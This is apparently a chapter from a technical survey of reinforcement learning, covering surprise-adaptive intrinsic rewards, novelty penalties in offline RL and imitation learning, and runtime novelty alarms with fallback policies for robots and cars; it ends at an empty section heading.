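A designer may not know in advance whether an environment is stable. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), the agent therefore chooses its reward at the start of each episode, either log p(s) to avoid surprise or −log p(s) to seek it, and keeps that reward until the episode ends. The state given to the policy includes this choice and the density model's parameters.

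A *multi-armed bandit* makes the choice. This is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the best results. There is no task reward to judge by, so the feedback after an episode is

|H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy of the density model at the end of the episode and H_random is its average for an agent that acts at random. The reasoning is that a random agent has no control over its surroundings, so a large difference in either direction is evidence of control.

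Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 20. If avoiding surprise lowers it to 12, the feedback is 0.4. If seeking surprise raises it to 22, the feedback is 0.1, so the bandit chooses avoiding surprise more often. The bandit also adds a bonus of c√(ln t / N) to each option's average, where t is the number of episodes so far, N is the number of times that option has been chosen, and c is √2 or 2. After 90 episodes of avoiding and 10 of seeking, with c = √2, the totals are 0.72 for avoiding and 1.06 for seeking. The bandit therefore chooses seeking again, which tests whether the policy has become better at it.

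Earlier methods switched between the two aims on a fixed schedule. Hugessen and colleagues tested their bandit in three simple environments, with five seeds each:

| Environment | Avoiding surprise | Seeking surprise | Bandit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with nothing else moving | Stood still | Found the goal | Seeking |
| Tetris | Survived | Did not solve the game | Avoiding |
| Large field of moving butterflies | Caught butterflies | Avoided them | Avoiding |

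Catching butterflies lowers the entropy because a caught butterfly no longer moves. On the large field, the agent with the bandit caught more than half of them without being rewarded for it.

On a small field, the bandit chose to seek surprise, and its agent learned to avoid the butterflies. Catching them changed the entropy there about as much as avoiding them did. Hugessen and colleagues also varied the number of butterflies on the large field. When there were very many, even a random agent caught a lot of them, so the agent could change the entropy more by avoiding them. When there were very few, the bandit chose to avoid surprise, and the agent caught almost all of them. For numbers in between, the bandit switched back and forth between seeking and avoiding surprise.

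The feedback therefore reflects what the agent can change most, which may not be what the designer wants. The same limitation appeared in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In Freeway, the agent with the bandit scored about as well as one trained on task reward, and it also did well in Breakout. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on task reward had about the same entropy as a random one, so entropy was of little use for learning to play.

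### One reward for both kinds of environment

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) object that switching between opposite rewards keeps changing the agent's objective. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this problem by including the choice of reward in the state, but the agent still has to learn two behaviours.

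Furutanpey and Dustdar instead use a single reward, equal to information gain minus a penalty for randomness. Once the agent has learned how often a random door opens, only the penalty remains, so the agent prefers more predictable actions. They estimated information gain mainly from visit counts, because the disagreement in their ensemble had shrunk to almost nothing.

This agent, PRIME, was tested on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field, with 15 seeds. The maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes.

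| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |

SMiRL failed in the maze, as expected from the dark-room objection. More surprisingly, RND caught more butterflies than SMiRL, even though SMiRL is meant to suit environments like the field. The gap is too large to be chance. It may be because an agent that keeps moving around a small field runs into many butterflies anyway.

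RND's results also weaken the case for a more complicated reward, since it did perfectly in the maze and almost as well as PRIME on the field. PRIME succeeded in the maze earlier in training, but by the end it reached the exit in only about 4% of episodes. The other agents without task reward declined too. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, because an agent can learn nothing more from a maze it has fully explored. They did not compare PRIME with the bandit.

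There is less recent work on rewarding familiarity than on exploration. In their 2026 comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, Keller and colleagues describe three families. The first rewards prediction error or uncertainty, the second rewards reaching rarely visited states, and the third rewards the agent when its own choices have distinguishable outcomes. None of these descriptions includes a preference for familiar states.

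A related approach rewards predictable actions instead of predictable states. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) adds α log q to the task reward, where q is the probability that a learned model gives to the agent's action. The model receives the previous action and summaries of the states before and after the current one. Regular, repeating movements are easy to predict from these inputs, so they receive more reward. The agent still receives task reward, so standing still is not the best policy if the task requires movement.

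## Keeping a policy close to the data it learned from

A SMiRL agent compares each state with the earlier states of its own episode. Designers can also measure familiarity against fixed records, such as driving logs, hospital files or an expert's demonstrations. This is most useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot try an action to see whether it works.

### Why a policy drifts away from its records

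Many agents learn an *action value*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that never appear in the records. The network has no outcomes to learn from for those actions, so it extrapolates.

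Suppose the maze robot's records contain only the action "forward" at one junction, with a value of 5. Four other actions are possible there, each with a true value of 4, and the network estimates them at 2, 3, 5 and 6. These estimates average 4, so the network isn't biased overall, but the learning target uses the highest estimate, 6. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the state before the junction gets a target of 5.94 instead of 4.95. The error then spreads to earlier states, and the policy learns to take an untried action that is worse than the recorded one.

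Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that an agent that can still act in the environment corrects this kind of mistake by itself. It takes the overrated action, gets a lower return than predicted and reduces its estimate, whereas an offline agent never gets that return.

An algorithm that doesn't penalise untried actions can do very badly when it learns from recorded data. Yang and colleagues list results for one common example, soft actor-critic (SAC), on D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. On recordings of experts controlling three simulated robots, SAC scored 0.7, 0.7 and −0.8. On a much more varied data set for one of those robots, it scored 86.8 and beat all six offline methods in the comparison, though it did far worse on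 the equivalent data for the other two. Expert recordings are good examples to follow, but they include so few actions that the network has to extrapolate almost everywhere.

### Scores that need no outcome

A novelty penalty makes untried actions less attractive. To apply the penalty, the agent must score actions that nobody has taken, so it cannot use several of the novelty scores that work for exploration.

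| Score | Needed besides the state and action | Works for an untried action |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error | The next observation | No |
| Learning progress | The next observation | No |
| Gap between prior and posterior | The next observation | No |
| RND error | Nothing | Yes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Nothing | Yes |
| Autoencoder error on the state and action | Nothing | Yes |

A world model could generate the missing observation, but comparing the model's prediction with its own output gives no evidence of whether the prediction is right.

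For this purpose, both of RND's networks need to receive the action as well as the state. In the Atari experiments, they received only the image, so every action in a familiar corridor would have the same low score.

### Rewarding an agent for resembling an expert

In *imitation learning*, the agent has an expert's demonstrations but no task reward. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But small mistakes take the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones.

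Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, reward the agent for staying near the demonstrations instead. They train an RND predictor on the expert's state–action pairs and then freeze it. The agent practises in the environment with the reward

r = exp(−σ × error),

where σ is a positive constant. With σ = 1, an error of 0 earns 1 and an error of 2 earns 0.14.

The designer chooses σ so that most expert pairs have rewards close to 1. If those pairs have errors near 0.001 and other pairs have errors near 0.05, σ = 1 gives rewards of 0.999 and 0.95, which hardly differ. With σ = 50, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.08.

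The exponential gives the agent partial credit for coming close to the expert's action. A reward of 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for all others would be simpler, but if the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an agent that starts at random would almost never match one exactly.

Wang and colleagues compared Random Expert Distillation (RED) with *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network keeps learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent gets more reward when that network cannot tell them apart. RED's reward function stays fixed during training, which makes learning steadier.

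In a simulator, a person drove once along a straight track with obstacles, covering a distance of 7,485. Over five runs, the RED agent averaged 4,825 before a collision, compared with 1,033 for behavioural cloning and 795 for GAIL. A version that used an autoencoder's error instead of RND reached 4,378, so the approach doesn't depend on random targets. The reward fell almost to zero in collisions and near-collisions, although nobody had labelled any states dangerous. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because only RED and the autoencoder version received an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstration.

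RED did much worse with less data. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) kept only one step in twenty from four demonstrations, leaving about 200 state–action pairs. The table gives both papers' scores on simulated robot tasks.

| Task | RED, all steps | GAIL, all steps | RED, one step in 20 | GAIL, one step in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 | 3,614 | 1,057 | 3,827 |
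| HalfCheetah | 3,072 | 4,516 | 0 | 4,605 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 | 4,878 | 2,373 | 5,295 |
| Ant | 3,553 | 3,187 | 1,006 | 1,013 |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The 2020 scores come from the best of five training runs. In 2019, RED did well on HalfCheetah and Ant only when its policy started as a clone of the expert.

With few examples, the predictor may treat the expert's unrecorded steps as unfamiliar. An untrained agent also gets little guidance when everything it does is far from the demonstrations. With σ = 1, an error of 10 earns a reward of 0.00005 and an error of 8 earns 0.0003, so improving makes almost no difference to the reward. By contrast, GAIL's reward depends on how often the agent does something compared with the expert, so it pushes an untrained agent away from its current behavior.

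The 2020 remedy was to multiply the two rewards. If an unfamiliar action earns 0.05 from RED and 0.9 from GAIL, the product is 0.045, whereas the sum would be 0.95. Adding the rewards did noticeably worse in preliminary experiments. On a simulated humanoid, the product scored 10,590 with a standard deviation of 52, while GAIL alone averaged 8,781 with a standard deviation of 3,113 because it occasionally crashed. RED alone learned a poorer gait and scored 6,012, but it never crashed in 50 test runs.

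### Imitation in a world model's latent space

Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, compute the score on a world model's latent state and the action. They use two predictors with the same five fixed targets. One predictor trains on the expert's data and the other on the agent's own. If dₑ is the score from the expert predictor and dₐ the score from the agent's, the reward in their experiments is

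r = σ(0.8dₑ × −1 + 0.2dₐ).

The agent therefore receives more reward for resembling the expert and a little more for departing from its own usual behavior. With σ = 1, an agent early in training with dₑ = 2 receives −1.58 for a familiar action with dₐ = 0.1 and −1.0 for a new one with dₐ = 3, so it keeps trying new actions. Once it behaves like the expert and both scores are 0.1, it receives −0.06. This reward also keeps changing at large distances, where RED's exponential is almost flat.

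On six robot manipulation tasks, the method succeeded in 81–99% of attempts, and it beat all four other methods on each task. In "Stick Pull", it succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 34% for the next best method. Li and colleagues also tried using only five demonstrations on two tasks, and the method reached the expert's level on both. However, five complete demonstrations can contain many more than 200 steps, so this is an easier test than the one RED failed.

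Computing the reward from the latent state was essential for complicated robots. When Li and colleagues used raw observations instead, the agent did slightly worse on a simple task and failed completely on a high-dimensional one.

### Subtracting novelty from estimated values

Unlike a RED agent, an offline agent can't practise in the environment and learns only from recorded data. Rezaeifar and colleagues call their approach to offline learning *anti-exploration* because it subtracts the novelty bonus that an exploring agent would add to its reward.

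It matters where the agent subtracts the score. If b is the novelty score, one might train on

r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

This does almost nothing, because the pair (s, a) comes from the records and has a score near zero. The untried actions are inside the maximum, so the penalty has to go there:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

At the junction, suppose "forward" has a score of 0 and the action with the estimate of 6 has a score of 3. The penalty lowers that action's value from 6 to 3. If it also keeps the other untried actions below 5, "forward" has the highest value and the target returns to 4.95. With the penalty on the reward instead, the target would still be 5.94. The two versions lead to the same policy only if the agent can update the value of every state–action pair, which offline data doesn't allow.

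Rezaeifar and colleagues also show how anti-exploration relates to methods that penalise a policy for differing from the one that produced the data. They turn the novelty scores into a stand-in for that policy that gives familiar actions high probabilities. With their scale settings at 1, two actions with novelty scores of 0 and 3 get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Penalising the KL divergence from this stand-in becomes equivalent to subtracting the novelty score as the weight on the divergence approaches zero and the stand-in concentrates its probability on the most familiar action.

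RND performed poorly in their experiments. They judged it "not discriminative enough" to separate recorded actions from other actions, perhaps because random networks extract useful features from images but not from joint readings. They used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder instead, and their agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on locomotion and hand manipulation tasks.

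### What was wrong with RND

In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) found instead that RND did distinguish untried actions from recorded ones, but that the policy could not find the actions with low scores.

An agent with continuous actions can't compare every action, so its policy network follows the slope of the estimated value minus the penalty. Suppose the action is a steering angle, and the recorded angle of 0° has a score of 0.1. The policy currently chooses 40°, which has a score of 2, but between the two angles, at 20°, the score is 3. The scores correctly rank 40° as less familiar than 0°, but the policy stays at 40° because the penalty rises on the way to 0°.

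The problem came from joining the state and action into one list of inputs for the fixed network. Nikulin and colleagues replaced this with *feature-wise linear modulation* (FiLM), in which one input sets a multiplier and an offset for features that the network computes from the other. A feature of 3 with a multiplier of 1.5 and an offset of −1 becomes 3.5. With this change, the policy could minimise the penalty. Their agent, SAC-RND, performed about as well as methods that train an ensemble of value networks.

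Yang and colleagues then replaced RND with DRND, their variant with several random targets. The table gives average D4RL scores for 18 locomotion data sets and for six AntMaze data sets, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. TD3+BC and ReBRAC penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions, and CQL directly lowers the estimated values of untried actions.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
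|---|---|---|
| SAC, no penalty on untried actions | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 |
| SAC-RND, as listed by Yang and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| SAC-RND, as reported by Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| SAC-DRND | 86.0 | 76.0 |

Both RND methods clearly solve the overestimation problem on these tasks, but it is much less clear whether DRND improves on RND. Yang and colleagues took their SAC-RND scores from a separate comparison. Against the scores originally reported for SAC-RND, DRND leads by only 0.8 points in locomotion and is slightly behind in AntMaze. The stronger argument for DRND is that its results vary less between runs. On one medium-sized maze, SAC-RND averaged 38.5 with a spread of 29.4, while SAC-DRND averaged 86.2 with a spread of 5.4.

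### Penalties inside a learned model

An offline agent can also train a world model on the records and practise in imagined experience. The risk is that the model invents profitable outcomes in places it knows nothing about, and the policy learns to go there. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, make unfamiliar regions of the model unattractive. MOReL sends the simulated agent to a low-reward dead end, while MOPO trains on

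r − λu(s, a),

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ a weight. Subtracting from the reward works here because the imagined steps include untried actions.

Accounts of MOPO differ on what u measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as ensemble disagreement. According to *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), each model in the ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution, and u is the size of the largest predicted covariance. The two measures can give very different results. Models that have learned the chance door's odds agree but still predict a high variance, so the second measure would keep a cautious robot away from a familiar door.

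A penalty's usefulness also depends on how accurate its uncertainty estimate is. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) cites evidence that inaccurate estimates lower performance and weaken generalisation. It treats the model as a random variable and includes uncertainty about the model in the policy's objective, instead of penalising each step separately.

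No method clearly leads in 2025 and 2026. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an uncertainty penalty but uses a different kind of world model, and reports the best results on D4RL locomotion among the methods it tested, including MOPO. The methods it names don't include SAC-RND or SAC-DRND. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises the policy against the worst transitions that are plausible given the data, and reports the best D4RL average among the methods it compared. These results can't be combined into one ranking because each paper chose its own comparison methods.

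### What too strong a penalty costs

Suppose a recorded action has a value of 5 and a novelty score of 0, while an untried action has a true value of 8, correctly estimated, and a novelty score of 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the untried action counts as 6 and the agent takes it. With a weight of 2, it counts as 4 and the agent takes the recorded action instead. As the weight grows, the estimated values matter less, until the agent always takes the most familiar action.

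At that point, the policy is an imitation of whoever produced the data. Nikulin and colleagues observed this when they removed the value network and trained a policy only to minimise the penalty. Imitation is acceptable if the data comes from an expert, but an agent that copies a poor driver will drive poorly. They also had to tune the weight separately for each data set, which is awkward offline because the obvious way to compare two weights is to try both policies in the environment.

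*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether agents need a penalty at all. Its simplest example is a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contains only plays on it. An ensemble's disagreement is about ten times larger for the second machine, so an agent penalized heavily enough for disagreement never tries it, however well it pays.

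The alternative agent has no penalty but remembers what has happened since it was switched on. It tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. Suppose it spends 10 of its 100 plays on the test. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, the agent averages 0.9 per play instead of 0.5. If the second machine pays only 10% of the time, the agent averages 0.46, which is 0.04 less than it would have averaged without the test.

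Without a penalty, the agent needs another way to control overestimation. Ni and colleagues use much longer imagined sequences than usual, typically 64 to 512 steps. The agent adds up the imagined rewards and uses its value estimate only for what comes after the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200, so an overestimate does less harm. Long sequences also accumulate errors from the world model, so the agent ends a sequence once ensemble disagreement, which serves as the novelty score, passes a threshold. This limits how far the agent relies on its model without penalizing unfamiliar actions.

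On 33 data sets, this agent performed about as well as the leading methods that use penalties, and it set new best results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the data was of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage, where imitation helps least. But it depends on trying unfamiliar actions after deployment, and a bad choice could do far more harm in a hospital or a car than at a slot machine, where it loses only a few payouts.

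Pessimism can also stop an agent from using a rule that it could have learned. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, trained agents to move a point to a goal on a plane. The recorded paths led mainly to goals on the upper half of a circle, and the tests used goals all the way round. The same rule works for every goal, since the point only has to move towards it. An agent based on CQL stayed in the upper half even when it learned from clean expert data, while an agent with no penalty overestimated untried actions and took odd routes. The most reliable agent imitated the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that had turned out well, and it did not avoid unfamiliar goals.

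## Setting an alarm and deciding what follows it

A robot already at work needs an alarm for changes such as a bricked-up corridor, because a penalty on unfamiliar actions only shapes its policy during training. The designer has to choose the novelty score that triggers the alarm and what the robot should do next.

### From a score to an alarm

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the errors on familiar data. Suppose the maze robot drives 10,000 steps through corridors it knows, and its error is below 0.30 on 9,900 of them. With a threshold of 0.30, about 1% of ordinary steps will set off the alarm. This share is the *false-alarm rate*. The 10,000 steps should not come from the model's training data, because a model usually makes smaller errors there and the threshold would be too low.

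*DeepGuard* (2021), a monitor for self-driving cars, fits a gamma distribution to an autoencoder's errors on normal driving and takes the threshold from the fitted curve. The curve can give a threshold even at error levels that rarely appear in the recordings, provided that it fits the data.

False alarms can be more common in use than the designer intended. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports false alarm rates of 10% for a target of 5%, and 5% for a target of 1%, in tests beyond nominal driving conditions. Its monitor could detect signs of trouble up to six seconds before the car misbehaved.

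Even if the false-alarm rate really is 1%, that is high for an alarm the robot checks at every step. If steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 300-step episode is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Limiting false alarms to 5% of episodes would require a rate of about 0.017% per step, or one step in 5,850. Real prediction errors are not independent because consecutive camera images look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run lasted 30 steps, a 1% rate would affect only about one episode in ten.

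One remedy is to ignore brief alarms. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) describes a video-streaming system that reacts only when its novelty detector goes off three times in a row.

Another is to add up the deviations over time. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score − μ − Δ),

where μ is the normal average score and Δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit λ. Suppose μ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and λ = 3. If something changes and the score settles at 2.2, each step adds 0.7, and the total passes 3 on the fifth step. A single spike of 3 adds only 1.5, which three normal steps then remove. A fixed threshold of 2.5 would do the opposite, reacting to the spike and never to the lasting change. The price is that the designer has to choose Δ and λ.

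### Calibrating on whole runs

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from complete runs, which avoids the problem of many steps per episode. The designer records the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and places the threshold near the top of those scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for robot arms.

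With 50 runs and a target of 10%, the threshold is the 46th value when each run's highest score is sorted in ascending order. A new run of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its highest score has a 5/51 chance, or 9.8%, of exceeding the threshold. This probability applies to the whole run, regardless of its length.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires enough recorded runs. With only ten, the strictest possible threshold is the highest recorded score, and a new run exceeds it with a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%, so ranking ten runs can't guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate. The guarantee also requires the new run to resemble the recorded ones. It limits false alarms but not missed problems, because the calibration data contains no problems.

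This procedure works with any novelty score. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes using it with a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error, and with a network that maps familiar images close to the centre of a sphere and scores new images by their distance from that centre.

### Judging an alarm

The *detection delay* is the number of steps between the moment a change first becomes observable and the alarm. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that went off at random on half of all steps would have an average delay of one step.

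The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures how well the score separates novel steps from normal ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If three normal steps score 1, 2 and 4 and two novel steps score 3 and 5, the novel step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1, and one that ranks steps no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

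How often changes happen also matters. Suppose a change occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes, and the alarm detects 95% of changes but also goes off in 5% of ordinary episodes. In 1,000 episodes, it will produce about 50 false alarms and one real one. An operator who has to inspect the robot each time will soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

### A rule without a tuned threshold

A designer who tunes a threshold needs some idea of what will go wrong and how large the errors will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of novelty detection, since the changes that matter are the ones nobody anticipated. Their rule compares three divergences that DreamerV2 can compute at every step.

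The rule measures the KL divergence of DreamerV2's posterior, which uses both the history and the current image, from three less informed estimates:

- D_history, from the estimate that uses the history alone, which is DreamerV2's usual prior
- D_image, from the estimate that uses the image with an empty history
- D_blank, from the estimate that uses neither

The alarm goes off if

D_history > D_blank − D_image.

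The right-hand side measures how much closer the image by itself brings the model to its final estimate than a blank input does. In a familiar place, the image makes only small corrections, so D_history stays low.

Suppose the latent state has one variable, whether a door is open, and the posterior always gives the door's actual position a probability of 0.99. The table uses invented probabilities for the three other estimates.

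| Step | History alone | Image alone | Neither | D_history | D_blank − D_image | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens as usual | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.57 | No |
| The door jams | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.91 | 0.57 | Yes |
| The door opens, but has strange new paint | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.90 | Yes |
| A chance door opens | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 | Yes |

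For the jammed door, D_history is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.91, because the model's prediction from the robot's history gave an open door a probability of 0.95. With the strange paint, the image alone misleads the model more than having no image would, so the right-hand side is negative. D_history is a divergence and can't be negative, so it exceeds the right-hand side and the alarm goes off whatever the model predicted from the history.

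The last row is a false alarm caused by randomness the model already accounts for. This is less of a problem in the real system, whose latent state has 32 variables, because the divergences are summed over all of them. If the other 31 variables behave as in the first row, the chance door brings D_history to 1.4 and the right-hand side to 18.1, so there is no alarm. But the same summing also hides a jammed door that affects only one variable. With these numbers, the jam would have to affect seven of the 32 variables to set off the alarm. The rule has no threshold to tune, but its sensitivity still depends on how the model spreads information over its latent state.

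Zollicoffer and colleagues also point out that KL divergences don't behave like ordinary distances, so a step can break the rule without being novel. They present the rule as a useful approximation, not a guarantee. The rule also needs a well-trained model, since it flagged everything early in training.

### How well the rule worked

To test the rule, Zollicoffer and colleagues kept the trained agents unchanged and altered their environments. Besides making the cars in Freeway invisible, they broke a door in a grid world, disabled one of the agent's arms in Boxing, and lengthened the legs of simulated robots. They ran 300 episodes in each altered environment according to the main text, but 50,000 steps according to an appendix.

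The main comparison was with the *recurrent implicit quantile network* (RIQN), an earlier detector by Danesh and Fern. RIQN trains an ensemble of five models, here on a million normal transitions, to predict each feature of the next observation. Its score for a feature is the average distance between the sampled predictions and the observed value, and it runs a separate CUSUM on every feature. The researchers adjusted its Δ and λ for the different environments.

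In the four unaltered Atari games, the divergence rule had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01. RIQN's rates were 0.17 in Boxing, 0.24 in Freeway, 0.39 in Kangaroo and 0.43 in Seaquest. In the grid world with a key and a door, RIQN's rate reached 0.52. RIQN's rates may be high partly because it monitors every feature separately. If each of 20 independent features had a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one would trigger a false alarm on 18% of steps.

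However, "at most 0.01" covers a wide range. If the figure is a rate per step, a value of 0.01 would still mean an alarm in most long episodes. Scores also tended to be higher in the first few steps of an episode, before the model had any history, so a designer might reasonably ignore alarms in those steps.

The next table shows some of the results for altered environments, with delays in steps.

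| Change | Delay, divergence rule | AUC, divergence rule | Delay, RIQN | AUC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Seaquest: unlimited oxygen | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 16.0 | 0.701 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Four-legged robot: longer shins | 1.00 | 0.908 | 13.3 | 0.806 |
| Two-legged walker: mild image noise | 17.6 | 0.573 | 2.73 | 0.883 |
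| Four-legged robot: stronger joint damping | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

Changes to the picture or to the rules of a game were mostly easy to detect. Both methods almost completely failed to detect either the stronger damping or a smaller increase, for which the divergence rule had an AUC of 0.512. The models received only camera images in these tests, and a robot with stiffer joints probably looks much the same from one image to the next.

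RIQN had the higher AUC on all four simulated robots when the researchers added mild noise to the images. It was also quicker in most of the tests with a pole balanced on a cart, but its false-alarm rate was 68% in the unaltered version of that task, so the speed is of little use. In Seaquest without enemies, RIQN's AUC was only 0.272, which means that novel steps usually scored lower than normal ones, presumably because the game is easier to predict without enemies.

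Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the average pixel difference between the image decoded from the prior and the one decoded from the posterior. It raised few false alarms on Atari, but it needed a tuned threshold and generally detected changes less well than the divergences did. With plain reconstruction error, they found no threshold that separated the normal grid world from one with added lava.

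The divergence rule ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times as fast on the robot tasks. It also worked with a transformer-based world model in Freeway, but with detection delays of 3 to 13 steps, compared with almost none for DreamerV2. It can't be used with a diffusion model that generates images directly, because there are no latent distributions to compare.

Zollicoffer and colleagues devised the rule before they chose Atari and the robot tasks for testing, so they are less likely to have shaped it to fit these changes. Such fitting is a risk in this field because the people who design a detector usually also design the changes it is tested on.

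### The far side of the door

In one test, the alarm went off for something that had been in the environment all along. The agent had learned to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal on the right side of a small map. It always walked from left to right, so it had no reason to look back at the door from the other side.

The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only the agent's interactions with this fake goal as novel. The divergence rule classified steps with an accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the pixel comparison and 0.21 for RIQN. The view back through the open door triggered many of its alarms. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, the rule's accuracy rose to 0.91.

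Whether those alarms were mistakes is debatable. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the view was new to the model, and the accuracy was low because they counted only the fake goal. But a designer who wants to know whether the building itself has changed will get poor results from a model trained only on the agent's habitual route. As the agent gets better at its task, it visits fewer kinds of states, so the problem can get worse. Driving the robot through the building along routes its task doesn't require is a simple precaution before deployment.

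### Handing control to a cautious policy

After an alarm, the robot can switch to a simpler policy that does not depend on the learned model. Richter and Roy's *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017) describes a robot that steers by camera with a neural network. An autoencoder checks each image, and if the image is too unfamiliar, the robot reverts to a slower, safe policy. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot drove 50% faster with the network than with the safe policy.

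False alarms slow the robot only slightly in this arrangement. In a familiar building, it covers a given distance in 67% of the time the safe policy takes. If false alarms make it drive at the safe policy's speed for a tenth of that distance, the figure rises to 0.9/1.5 + 0.1 = 70%. Richter and Roy could therefore use a sensitive alarm.

The robot also gathers training data while it drives cautiously, so the unfamiliar place gradually becomes familiar. Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, extends this idea to a robot that starts with no training. Everything is novel at first, so the robot drives cautiously everywhere, and it speeds up in one type of environment after another as it learns.

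*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) argues that the autoencoder might not work as well outdoors. Richter and Roy tested it on a model race car in a hallway, where images are simple. On a street, the shapes of clouds and the colours of shop signs would raise the reconstruction error even though they are irrelevant to steering. The paper suggests checking only the parts of the image that influence the steering network.

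Rotman and colleagues studied the same kind of handover in video streaming, where failures injure no one and experiments are easy to repeat. The learned policy, Pensieve, picks the resolution for each few seconds of video. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video is buffered. They used six sets of network conditions, two recorded and four artificial, and tested every combination of training and test conditions.

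When training and test conditions matched, Pensieve beat the simple rule every time. When they differed, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing resolutions at random. With an alarm and a fallback, performance under matching conditions fell between that of Pensieve alone and that of the simple rule because of false alarms. Rotman and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable.

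Three alarms were tuned to perform equally well when training and test conditions matched. One was a standard novelty detector applied to recent network speeds. The other two used ensemble disagreement, one among five value functions and the other among five complete agents. Over the 30 mismatched combinations, all three improved on plain Pensieve's worst-case, average and median performance. The novelty detector had the best average and worst case. The value-function alarm had the best single result because it sometimes kept Pensieve in control where it was still doing well.

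Disagreement between complete agents did worse on average than random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. They would then disagree even under familiar conditions, so the designer would have to set a high threshold. The novelty detector was also the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds, whereas a single agent took about eight hours.

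### Retraining after an alarm

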